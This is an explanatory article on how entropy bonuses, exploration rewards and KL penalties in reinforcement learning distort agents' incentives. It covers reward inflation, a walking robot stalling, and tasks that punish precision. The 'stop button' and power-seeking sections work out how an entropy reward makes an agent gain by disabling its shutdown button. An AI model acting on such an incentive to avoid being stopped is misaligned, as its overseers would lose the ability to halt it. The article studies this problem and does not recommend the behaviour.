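# Unintended incentives created by entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties

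## What are entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties?

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk, but for part of its training the robot did the splits and stayed on the ground. The algorithm gave it a reward for moving forward and a small reward at every step for acting randomly. A robot doing the splits neither fell over nor reached its destination, so it kept receiving the reward for randomness.

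Entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties are three kinds of term that designers of reinforcement learning systems commonly add to the reward for the task itself. An entropy bonus rewards random behaviour. An exploration reward favours what is new or surprising to the agent. A KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty reduces the agent's reward for behaving differently from some reference. Designers add these terms to make training work better, and often they do. But each term also changes what the training rewards, so it can change the agent's behaviour in ways nobody planned.

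### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to the next situation. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is a run from the start to an end point, such as reaching a goal or falling. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually discounted by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

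Suppose a robot earns 10 points when it reaches a door and nothing before that, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it reaches the door on the third step, two steps after the first, the return is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. If it takes a detour and arrives on the fifth step, the return is 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, so it favours the shorter route even though nobody wrote a rule about speed.

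The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode as one complete response. The policy is the model itself. The task reward usually comes only at the end, for example for a correct answer, and γ is nearly always 1, so a correct answer gets the same reward after a thousand tokens as after ten.

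### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy in situation s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Four equally likely actions give log 4, about 1.39 nats, which is the most that four actions can give. If the agent takes one action 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, the entropy drops to about 0.17, and if it always takes the same action the entropy is zero. For a language model choosing among 128,000 tokens the ceiling is about 11.8 nats per token. Robots often choose from a continuous range instead, such as how hard to turn a joint, and there entropy can go below zero. A uniform choice between −1 and 1 has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, but any choice confined to a range narrower than 1 has a negative one.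 An entropy bonus for such a robot can therefore turn into a charge.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. From a reference policy π₀ it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on actions that are rare under π₀. Its value depends on the order of the policies, and is 1.22 nats from the 97/1/1/1 policy to a uniform one but 2.08 nats in the other direction. The standard penalty for language models puts the trained policy first, so it averages over text that the trained model generates.

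Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two parts ties the quantities together:

KL(π‖π₀) = −H(π) − E_π[log π₀(a)]

The last term is an average over actions drawn from π. If π₀ is uniform over n actions, log π₀ equals −log n whatever the agent does, and the divergence is log n − H(π). In the example, 1.39 − 0.17 gives the 1.22 above. A KL penalty towards a uniform policy is therefore an entropy bonus, up to a constant. With any other reference, log π₀ varies from action to action, so the penalty favours both randomness and the actions the reference makes likely.

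The constant isn't always harmless. Entropy over a finite set of actions is never negative, so an agent that collects it at every step gains by making the episode longer, whereas a KL penalty is never positive, so further steps can only reduce the agent's total reward from that term or leave it unchanged. In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) changed one line of a standard game-playing algorithm and tested it on Atari video games. With an entropy bonus the agents seemed to do slightly better than the standard version, and with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy they did worse. The paper suggests that a positive constant in the reward encourages longer episodes, which is the natural explanation, though two runs per game is thin evidence.

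### Why designers add the terms

Training can settle too early on a mediocre strategy, because once the policy gives that strategy a probability near 1, the agent rarely tries anything else. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added an entropy bonus to their algorithm, A3C, for this reason, and they trace the idea back to 1991. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, go further and make randomness part of the objective, so the agent aims to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible. Such an agent explores widely but still drops clearly hopeless options, and when several actions look equally good, it keeps trying all of them.

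Random action is not enough when rewards are rare. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row with four options each time, blind chance gets through about once in a million million attempts. An exploration reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The training algorithm computes it apart from the task, from novelty, surprise or learning, and adds it to the task reward with some weight w:

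r = r_task + w · r_exploration

One common exploration reward counts how often the agent has been in similar situations and is larger for the rarer ones. Another uses a second network trained to predict what will happen next, and rewards the agent according to the size of the prediction error. Yang and colleagues list half a dozen such methods for language models, some of which treat improbable text as novel. They point out that a model can raise its novelty score on that measure by writing incoherently.

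KL penalties first served to keep training stable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested one that measures the distance from the policy as it was just before the update, so the reference moves along with the agent and the penalty only limits the size of each step. For language models the reference usually stays put. It is the model as it was before reinforcement learning began, and designers then maximise

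E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and β sets the price of straying. Here the main motive is distrust of the score. It often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements which of two responses people prefer, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument: a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, add another motive for models that reason at length before answering, namely that the penalty helps preserve the abilities of the starting model.

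Some designers use an entropy bonus and a KL penalty together. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one language model to plant errors in mathematical reasoning and another to catch them, and applies both terms to each model to keep training stable. The identity above shows that both terms push towards randomness, but only the KL penalty also pulls the model towards text it was likely to produce at the start of training.

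### In the return, or only in the update

What such a term does to an agent depends heavily on where it enters the training. In soft actor-critic, entropy is part of the return. With discounting, the objective is

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

where α sets how much a nat of entropy is worth in units of task reward. This is an entropy reward. The value of an action now includes the randomness that the agent will be able to afford later. The expected return from a situation, with those future entropy rewards included, is its soft value, and soft actor-critic trains a network (the critic) to estimate it. An action that leads somewhere with many acceptable options gains from this, and an action that leads somewhere with only one workable move does not.

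A3C applies entropy only when it updates the policy. At each situation the agent has visited, it changes the policy in the direction

∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · (Rₜ − V(sₜ)) + α ∇H(π(·|sₜ))

Here ∇ is the change in the policy's parameters that raises a quantity fastest, Rₜ is the return from the task reward alone, and V(sₜ) estimates the expected return. The left-hand part makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The right-hand part flattens the policy at sₜ. Neither Rₜ nor V includes entropy, so an action gets no credit for leading to a situation where the agent can act randomly. Entropy used this way is called an entropy regularizer. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and still one of the two dominant algorithms in language-model training, adds entropy at visited situations in the same way. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning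 for Robotics* (2026) presents it in that form.

A made-up example shows the difference. An agent at a fork can go left for a task reward of 1.0, into a corridor with one possible move, or right for 0.9, into a room with four equally good moves. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the entropy regularizer compares 1.0 with 0.9, and the best trade-off between reward and randomness at the fork is to go left 73 per cent of the time. The entropy reward adds 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, to the value of going right, which raises it to 1.04. The agent then goes right 60 per cent of the time, giving up task reward to reach a room where it can act randomly. Once in the room, it behaves the same way under both methods.

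A regularizer can still affect where an agent ends up, because a more random agent wanders more and learns from the returns of its own random behaviour. But it gives the agent no credit for reaching states where it will act randomly later. Schulman and colleagues, in the soft Q-learning paper, compare the KL term to a penalty on "mental effort": a term that appears only in the update covers the effort of the present choice but not the effort that choice will lead to. They call this form "naive" and the form in the return "proper". Yu and colleagues call the two forms "entropy cost" and "entropy reward", respectively.

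Experiments have produced different results on how much including entropy in the return affects scores. On six Atari games, with an entropy weight of 0.01, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel found that including it worked as well as leaving it out, or possibly slightly better. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) used the version of soft actor-critic for games with a fixed set of moves. When they removed entropy from the critic but kept it in the policy update, scores rose substantially across 20 Atari games, with five runs each. The algorithms differ in several ways, so the results don't directly contradict each other. One likely factor is the size of the entropy reward relative to the task reward, which was small and fixed in the earlier experiment but adjusted by the algorithm during training in the later one.

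With KL penalties, designers of language models face the same choice. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, had the penalty in its reward. GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, has it in the update. In both cases the raw material is a charge on each token,

β (log π(yₜ) − log π₀(yₜ))

with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. Zhang and Ba work out what follows from the placement. In the reward, every token answers for its own charge and for those of all the tokens after it. In the update, computed token by token, each answers only for itself. Take an opening word that is quite ordinary under the reference model but leads into a kind of proof that the reference model would hardly ever write. A penalty in the reward discourages the opening word too, and a penalty in the update leaves it alone. Zhang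 and Ba recommend the update for reasoning models, whose responses are long and whose rewards are reliable. The details of the calculation matter as well: *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares ways of estimating the penalty in both places and reports that training became unstable or collapsed in two of the set-ups where the estimate biased the update.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that when entropy is part of a language model's reward, the model can collect more of it just by writing more. At half a nat per token, 100 tokens yield 50 nats and 200 tokens yield 100, whatever the text is about. An exploration reward is nearly always part of the return too, and it has to be, because its purpose is to make the agent travel to situations it has not yet seen.

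### What "incentive" means

In this setting, a training objective creates an incentive for a change in behaviour if that change would raise the objective. Schulman and colleagues use the word this way in describing PPO. Their algorithm compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once the ratio has moved far enough (typically 20 per cent), clipping stops the objective from improving. This, they write, "removes the incentive" to move the ratio further. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes that clipping limits this incentive but not the ratio itself, which can still move further.

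An objective can also favour a behaviour that training never finds, because the agent never tries it. Even when training does find the behaviour, the policy need not contain anything like a desire for what the objective rewards. The walking robot had an incentive to stay in the episode, in the sense that staying raised its return. Its network turned joint and terrain readings into movements, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it represented entropy or the end of the episode as something to want or avoid.

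## Does an entropy reward make an agent avoid being stopped?

An entropy reward can make the end of an episode costly, because the agent collects it at every step before the end and never afterwards. Soft actor-critic builds this into its critic, which learns to match the target

r + γ(1 − d) [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and Q is the critic's estimate of their value. The term −α log π(a′|s′) is the entropy reward, which averages α times the entropy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls d a terminal flag. It equals 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. When the episode ends, everything in the brackets disappears, including all future entropy. The agent therefore loses reward by finishing if entropy is positive, and avoids a penalty if entropy is negative.

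Yu and colleagues call this effect "reward inflation" in either direction, and they note that any reward the algorithm generates itself can cause it. For a similar reason, agents with curiosity rewards sometimes learn to avoid dying in games.

### A chain of five nodes

The paper's smallest example is a row of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end, moves one node left or right at each step, and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. An agent that walks straight there loses at most 0.20, and no policy does better on task reward alone.

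The agent acts by choosing a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move it right. A uniformly random choice has 0.69 nats of entropy, so with the entropy weight α fixed at 0.2 it earns a bonus of 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14 per step. Subtracting the step penalty leaves about +0.09. Every extra step therefore adds to the agent's total reward, and with a discount factor of 0.99 an endless stream of such steps is worth about 9, so the agent does best by never finishing.

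Yu and colleagues trained three versions of the algorithm on this chain, with nine runs each. Ordinary soft actor-critic with the fixed weight made hardly any progress, while its critic's estimates kept climbing. The other two versions, SACLite and SACZero, both learned to reach the end. SACLite leaves entropy out of the critic but keeps it in the policy update, which turns the entropy reward into a regularizer. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its moving average, so a typical step earns no extra reward.

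Soft actor-critic usually adjusts α during training, lowering it when the policy is more random than a preset entropy target and raising it when the policy is less random. With this adjustment, the ordinary version reached the end every time but took longer. The incentive to stall lasts until α times the entropy drops below the step cost of 0.05, which for a fully random policy happens when α falls below about 0.07.

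The chain tests more than stalling, because to move right reliably the agent must also keep its chosen number inside a window 0.2 wide, where entropy can't exceed log 0.2, or −1.6. As a control, Yu and colleagues made the right-hand node an ordinary node where the agent could stay with no step penalty, so the episode had no real end. The window was as narrow as before, but all three versions, each with a self-adjusting weight, now did equally well.

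### The robot that did the splits

The walking robot faced the same incentive in a less artificial task. It received 300 points for walking the whole course, spread evenly along the way, and lost 100 if it fell, which also ended the episode. The robot has four motors, each taking a command between −1 and 1, so a uniformly random policy has an entropy of 4 × 0.69 = 2.77 nats. At the starting entropy weight of 1, about 108 steps of random twitching on the spot would earn as much reward as walking the whole course. By the time the splits appeared, the weight was lower and the policy less random, so the actual incentive was smaller.

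The behaviour began just after a million steps of training, when most episodes were running to the time limit of 1,600 steps. Reaching the time limit doesn't count as termination in these experiments, so the terminal flag stays at 0 and the critic values the last state as if the episode continued. The critic therefore valued a robot on the ground as if it would keep earning entropy reward forever.

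The algorithm kept lowering the weight, and the entropy reward faded at about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. It recovered slowly, perhaps because a robot that sits on the ground gathers little experience of walking. At 5 million steps, its score remained well below SACZero's.

Yu and colleagues found the splits by inspecting one half-trained model, and the 100-point penalty gives any robot a reason not to risk a fall. But the robots trained with SACLite and SACZero faced the same penalty and soon stopped behaving this way, so the entropy reward is the likely cause. On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACLite also beat SACZero. SACZero subtracts the average entropy reward, so a typical step earns nothing extra, but the robot still gains by seeking out situations where it can be more random than usual. Unlike potential-based shaping, SACZero isn't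 guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

The effect does not appear in every task. The three versions scored about the same on four standard locomotion tasks, even though three of those tasks end early if the robot gets into an unhealthy position. All four reward the robot at every step for moving fast, which probably outweighs the entropy reward. Some of the harm is also unrelated to endings, since ordinary soft actor-critic did much worse than SACLite on two of four robot-arm tasks that have no terminal state. Yu and colleagues suggest that the critic had to learn from a reward whose size kept changing as the algorithm adjusted the entropy weight, or that the entropy reward obscured the task.

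### What later work found

Yu and colleagues (2022) advise leaving entropy out of the critic, and later results mostly support this as a default with exceptions. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) recommend starting without entropy in the critic and deciding for each task whether to include it.

Asad and colleagues improved soft actor-critic's performance on Atari games by removing entropy from the critic. Including it did harm mainly when the algorithm adjusted the entropy weight automatically. With a fixed weight tuned to each game, soft actor-critic could do well with or without entropy in the critic. Asad and colleagues attribute the harm to the coupling between the entropy in the critic and the entropy in the policy update, which is a broader explanation than reward inflation. When they removed entropy from the policy update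 as well, the algorithm's score fell to about the level of random play.

Other evidence favours rewarding entropy. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation* (2024) reports that, on a simulated task called HandFlip, an agent scored 77 when its policy maximised entropy as part of its return but its critic left entropy out, and 56 when both left it out. *EXPO* (2025) describes a method for agents that start with recorded experience. The method adds entropy to the critic's target when there are few recordings, and the paper reports that this can improve performance.

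*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained soft actor-critic agents without an entropy term, then switched it on for some copies and left it off for others. The copies with entropy averaged 170 on one task and 11 on another, compared with 212 and 25 for the copies without it, though results varied enough between runs that the ranges overlap. Neither task can end early, so the gap can't be explained by agents delaying the end of an episode.

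*Reward Inflation* (2026) includes the narrower point about endings in an implementation note. It describes dividing rewards by their spread without subtracting an average, because a constant shift can alter the incentive to end an episode. The paper uses "reward inflation" in a different sense, to mean scaling rewards up as training goes on.

### When entropy is negative

With continuous actions, an entropy reward can instead encourage an agent to end the episode, because entropy can be negative. Suppose a motor command must lie between −0.05 and 0.05, a range of width 0.1. The most random policy possible has an entropy of log 0.1, or −2.3 nats, and every other policy has less. At an entropy weight of 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.46 reward per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted loss from continuing forever is at least 46. If the task gives no reward in the meantime,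 the agent gets a higher return by crashing immediately and taking a penalty of 40.

The entropy bonus can still be negative when the range of commands is wide, because the usual entropy target is negative. Designers commonly set the target to minus the number of action dimensions, as in *RIS-Enabled Wireless Channel Equalization* (2026), which applies soft actor-critic to radio signals. A robot with six motors then has a target of −6 nats. Once its policy's entropy reaches that target, an entropy weight of 0.05 subtracts 0.3 from the reward at each step, or 300 over an episode of 1,000 steps without discounting.

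For the walking robot, Yu and colleagues set the entropy target at about −1.6 nats per motor, or −6.4 in total. A single training run can therefore start by rewarding the agent for staying in the episode and later penalize it for staying. The penalty is usually small, because the entropy weight is usually small by then.

The sign of this incentive depends on the units. If an engineer writes the motor commands on a scale from −100 to 100 instead of −1 to 1, the entropy of the same physical behaviour rises by log 100, or 4.6 nats per motor. If the entropy weight stays the same, this change alone can make an agent gain by stalling instead of by crashing.

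### Counting action sequences

With a finite set of actions, entropy is never negative, and in a simple case the value of carrying on has an exact form. The best soft value an agent can reach from situation s satisfies

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp[(r(s, a) + γV(s′)) / α]

where s′ is the situation that action a leads to. Now suppose that there is no task reward, no discounting and no chance in how the world responds, and that T steps remain. Dividing by α and taking exponentials gives

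exp(V_T(s)/α) = Σₐ exp(V_{T−1}(s′)/α)

Write N_T(s) for the left-hand side. With no steps left the value is 0, so N₀ = 1, and with more steps N_T(s) is the sum of N_{T−1} over the situations one action away. That is the rule for counting the different sequences of actions open to the agent. The soft value is therefore

V_T(s) = α log N_T(s)

An agent with four actions and ten steps left has 4¹⁰ possible action sequences, or about a million. At α = 0.1, its soft value is 0.1 × log 4¹⁰, which is about 1.39. An agent that has been stopped has only one possible sequence, so its soft value is 0.1 × log 1, which is zero.

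With an entropy reward alone, the best policy picks every complete action sequence with equal probability, so it chooses each action in proportion to the number of sequences that begin with it. If the agent has four ordinary actions and a fifth that ends the episode, there are 1,398,101 possible sequences over ten steps, and only one begins with stopping. The agent therefore stops at the first step about once in 1.4 million episodes. If there is also a task reward, each sequence is weighted by exp(R/α), where R is its total task reward and α is the entropy coefficient. A large enough reward for stopping at the first step can then make that one sequence outweigh all the others.

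Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, derive the same recursion with discounting, in which later choices count for less. They propose it as a theory of behaviour in which animals act to keep their future paths varied, and food matters only because it lets them keep moving.

### A stop button

Discounting gives a finite price for being stopped even when the episode has no fixed length. Suppose an agent has four actions that make no difference to its task, an entropy weight of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Acting at random earns 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139 per step, and for ever after that is worth

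0.139 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 13.9

in units of task reward. Being stopped is worth zero. If somebody is about to press a stop button and the agent can disable it, disabling it raises the return at any cost below 13.9. If the whole task pays 10, avoiding the button is worth more than the task.

The entropy reward the agent loses by being stopped grows with the weight and with how far ahead the agent looks. Lowering the weight to 0.01 reduces the loss from 13.9 to 1.39, as does lowering the discount factor to 0.9 at the original weight. A discount factor of 0.999 raises it to 139. Designers could reward the agent for being stopped, but a small error in the amount would give it a strong preference. If the reward is half a unit below 13.9, the agent prefers carrying on by odds of about 148 to 1, and if it is half a unit above, the agent prefers stopping by the same odds.

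An entropy regularizer does not create this incentive to avoid being stopped. Suppose the agent can press the stop button itself, as a fifth action, and gets no task reward whether it continues or stops. The regularizer then makes all five actions equally likely, so the agent stops itself after five steps on average. Under the entropy reward, the best policy presses the button with a probability of about one in 10⁶⁰ at each step. No trained network is that precise, but the entropy reward clearly discourages pressing the button.

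A KL penalty towards a uniform policy also removes the incentive that an entropy reward creates to avoid being stopped, because the penalty never adds to the agent's reward for a further step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that replacing the entropy reward with this penalty removes the agent's preference for situations with more available actions.

In simulation, agents with only an entropy reward act to stay in the episode. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that moved through four rooms with a limited store of energy. It roamed widely when its energy was high and headed almost straight for food when it ran low. In another of their simulations, a mouse led a cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The researchers calculated the best policy directly for these small worlds. They also used soft actor-critic to train a four-legged robot with no task reward, ending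 the episode if its body touched the ground or rose too high. It learned to stay upright, walk and sometimes jump. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the approach to agents that can't see everything around them. These agents also switched between exploring and seeking food according to their energy.

All these agents avoid the end because the designer has modelled it as a state where only one action is available. Kiefer (2025) makes the related argument in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that their apparently purposeful behaviour depends on a "survival instinct" implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states.

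### Is this power-seeking?

An entropy reward depends on how randomly an agent chooses among its actions, whatever their results. It therefore doesn't directly reward seeking power, although an agent that disables its stop button can look as if it is doing so. Suppose one agent is in an open field where it can walk in four directions, and another is in a cell with four buttons that do nothing. Both can choose each of their four actions with equal probability at every step and collect the same entropy reward, so the agent in the cell would get no more of it by getting out.

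Other measures tell the field from the cell. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one called empowerment in 2005. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) restates their definition, which comes to

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the agent's next n actions reduces uncertainty about the situation Sₙ it ends up in. The maximum is over all ways of choosing those actions. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the log of the number of different situations the agent can reach. An agent taking five steps on a square grid has 1,024 possible action sequences but can finish on only 36 squares, so its action entropy can reach 6.9 nats while its empowerment is 3.6 nats. In the cell, its action entropy can also reach 6.9 nats, but its empowerment is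 zero.

Empowerment also differs from entropy in that the agent doesn't have to use its options to be rewarded. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the quantity measures what the agent could bring about, so an agent that seeks it may travel to a place with many exits and stay there. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated agents in the four-room world, the empowerment-seeking agents moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, while the entropy-seeking agent visited all four rooms.

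Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal entropic forces (2013) are closer to empowerment in this respect. They push a system towards conditions that leave open the widest variety of future paths, where a path is a course of events in the world. Kiefer notes that a generalised form of empowerment, in which the agent acts only at the first time step, corresponds to a version of this theory. Four buttons that change nothing would create no such force, because they add no variety to the course of events.

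An entropy reward can still lead an agent to acquire things if having them prolongs the episode or lets the agent act more randomly. The agent in the cell has a reason to leave if somebody is coming to switch it off. But most robots have the same motor commands wherever they are, so the entropy reward favours staying in the episode and avoiding situations that demand exact movements, and it favours gaining territory or resources only when they help with either.

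### The power-seeking theorems

Separate research reaches a similar conclusion about stopping without assuming an entropy reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. In this example, the player can either die at once or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. If the values assigned to these outcomes make dying best, swapping death's value with the cherry's gives an assignment in which surviving is best, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of values, at least twice as many favour survival as favour death.

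Their general theorem extends the result from optimal choices to any decision procedure that can be redirected in this way by changing its parameters, including some that choose quite badly. If each parameter setting that leads to outcome set A has n distinct counterparts that lead to set B, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. They define power as the ability to do well under a wide range of reward functions, so staying alive counts as seeking power. They also suggest that advanced reinforcement learning will produce agents that seek power in the real world, but they label this as speculation.

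Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results of this kind fall well short of showing that AI systems will disempower humanity. Keeping one's options open or avoiding shutdown is a much weaker aim than taking control from people. The theorems count over all possible reward functions, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. The agents in the models are also clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh reasons against doing so, and they lack even a modest moral sense.

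He also argues that the danger may have an easy technical fix, which is to replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown must give up counting states, and with it the argument that agents avoid shutdown.

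The objection about designers is weaker against an entropy reward. The designers have chosen a reward that encourages staying in the episode, and the stop-button calculation gives the size of the incentive without counting over other rewards. Dreamland, however, works even better here. If a stopped agent kept collecting the entropy bonus over four meaningless actions, being stopped would be worth the same 13.9 as carrying on, so the bonus would give the agent no reason to avoid it. Yu and colleagues' chain without a terminal node works on the same principle, and SACLite removes the incentive even more simply.

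None of this shows that deployed language models resist being stopped. Their training commonly uses an entropy regularizer or a KL penalty, and neither rewards the model for continuing. An entropy reward counted in the return would favour longer answers, but that return doesn't account for a person halting the system in use. A model could still learn to avoid shutdown in other ways, for instance from tasks that it can finish only if it keeps running. Researchers can't tell from the entropy term in the training objective whether a model has learned this, so they have to test the model itself.

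## Does an entropy reward steer agents away from tasks that need precision?

An entropy reward penalizes precision. If a motor command must stay within a fraction f of its range, the agent loses at least α log(1/f) of entropy reward at that step compared with choosing uniformly over the whole range, where α is the entropy weight. At a weight of 0.2, keeping one motor within a tenth of its range reduces the reward by at least 0.46 per step. An agent whose actions don't affect the task can choose uniformly and lose nothing.

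*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that losing entropy reward for acting precisely can lead an agent to favor a policy that fails at a task it could have done. The paper also describes tasks where the same distortion helps.

### A choice between two states

In the paper's smallest example, an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. The agent then chooses one more number and the episode ends. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of +1 and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An agent that maximizes only the task reward goes to the good state, picks a number near zero and receives +1.

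Now add an entropy reward with a weight of 1. With continuous actions, the sum in the formula for soft value becomes an integral, so each outcome counts in proportion to the width of the range that leads to it:

V(good) = log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61

V(bad) = log(2 × e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31

In the good state the agent earns 1, but staying inside the window limits its entropy to log 0.2, or −1.61. In the bad state it loses 1 but can choose from the whole range, which raises its maximum entropy to log 2, or 0.69. Adding reward and entropy, then discounting by 0.99, gives values at the first choice of −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad state. The bad state therefore has the higher value, although its task reward is 2 points lower.

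The exact optimum chooses each action in proportion to the exponential of its value, which sends the agent to the bad state 57 per cent of the time. Its average task reward is about −0.15, out of a possible +1. The soft actor-critic agent that Zhang and colleagues trained did worse, ending almost all its episodes in the bad state. It drew its actions from a bell curve squeezed into the permitted range, and the centre of the curve settled in the middle of the bad half. A bell curve narrow enough to fit the window also has less entropy than an even spread across it, which lowers the good state's value further. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

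More training would not fix this. An agent with a perfect critic and unlimited experience would still go to the bad state 57 per cent of the time, because that is the best policy for the objective the designers wrote down. Lowering the entropy weight does help. At a weight of about 0.87 the optimal agent is equally likely to go to either state, and at 0.2 it goes to the bad state only about once in 2,000 episodes. Using an entropy regularizer instead also helps, even at the original weight of 1. The agent then compares task values of +1 and −1 at the first choice, so it goes to the good state 88 per cent of the time.

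*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) points to a related property of regularizers. If a bell-shaped policy has separate parameters for its centre and its spread, an entropy regularizer applied at a visited situation widens the spread without moving the centre, so only the task reward determines which way the centre moves. An entropy reward can also move the centre, because it passes through the critic.

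### Adding traps to any problem

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem. In any decision problem with continuous actions, they pick a situation and insert a new state between it and each situation that can follow it. In the new state, one range of actions takes the agent to the situation it was already heading for, and another range ends the episode. A small reward for carrying on offsets the discounting from the extra step.

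An agent that maximises task reward always carries on, so its best policy stays the same. But the soft value of each new state depends on the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending. By adjusting these, the designer of the trap can give the new states any soft values, and so make the entropy-optimal policy at the chosen situation follow any distribution. If the designer does this everywhere, the entropy-optimal policy performs as badly as the worst policy in the original problem, while the true optimum is as good as before.

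The theorem shows that no entropy weight is safe for every problem, and the failure can occur even with good exploration and an accurate critic. But its traps are designed to cause this failure, so the theorem doesn't show how often ordinary tasks contain them.

In a problem with finitely many situations and n actions, an entropy reward with weight α is known to reduce task reward by at most α log n per step, on a discounted average. With four actions and a weight of 0.1, that limit is 0.139. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that if the problem stays fixed while the designer lowers the weight, the loss shrinks much faster than this limit, roughly as exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is a positive number that depends on the problem. A designer can therefore find a weight that does little harm in a given problem,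 though any fixed weight can still do more harm in some other problem.

The traps also need very uneven ranges. To hide an advantage of 10 points at a weight of 0.2, one range must be e⁵⁰ times as wide as the other, a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. No single motor has ranges that uneven, but the factors multiply over several motors and steps. If a machine has four rotors and each must stay within a tenth of its range, the factor is 10,000 per step, and six such steps in a row exceed the required factor.

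### A fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a quadruped

To see whether real control problems have this structure, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic, with the entropy weight fixed at 0.2, against PPO on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. PPO did better on three. In one, a wheeled vehicle had to follow a curved track at high speed, with a realistic model of how it slips. In another, a quadrotor drone had to follow a straight path while the agent set the speed of each of its four rotors separately. The third used a four-legged robot with eight joints.

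On the quadrotor, precise control reduces the entropy bonus by a large amount compared with the task reward. Suppose stable flight requires keeping all four rotors within a tenth of their range. With an entropy weight of 0.2, the agent then loses 1.84 points of bonus per step. The task reward falls by 5 points per step for each unit of distance from the target, so an agent that avoided this loss could drift 0.37 units further away and still earn the same total reward.

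The researchers also trained a second critic on the same experience but without entropy, and this critic did not influence the agent. They compared the two critics' values at moments when a mistake was about to become serious, such as when the vehicle was starting to leave the track. There, the critic without entropy gave high values only to a small region of actions that steered back towards the track while braking, and PPO had learned such an action. The critic with entropy gave high values to a broad region of actions, and the agent followed these values and went further off course. On the quadrotor, the soft actor-critic agent applied too little upward thrust and lost height, while PPO gave more power to the rear rotor and flew back towards the path.

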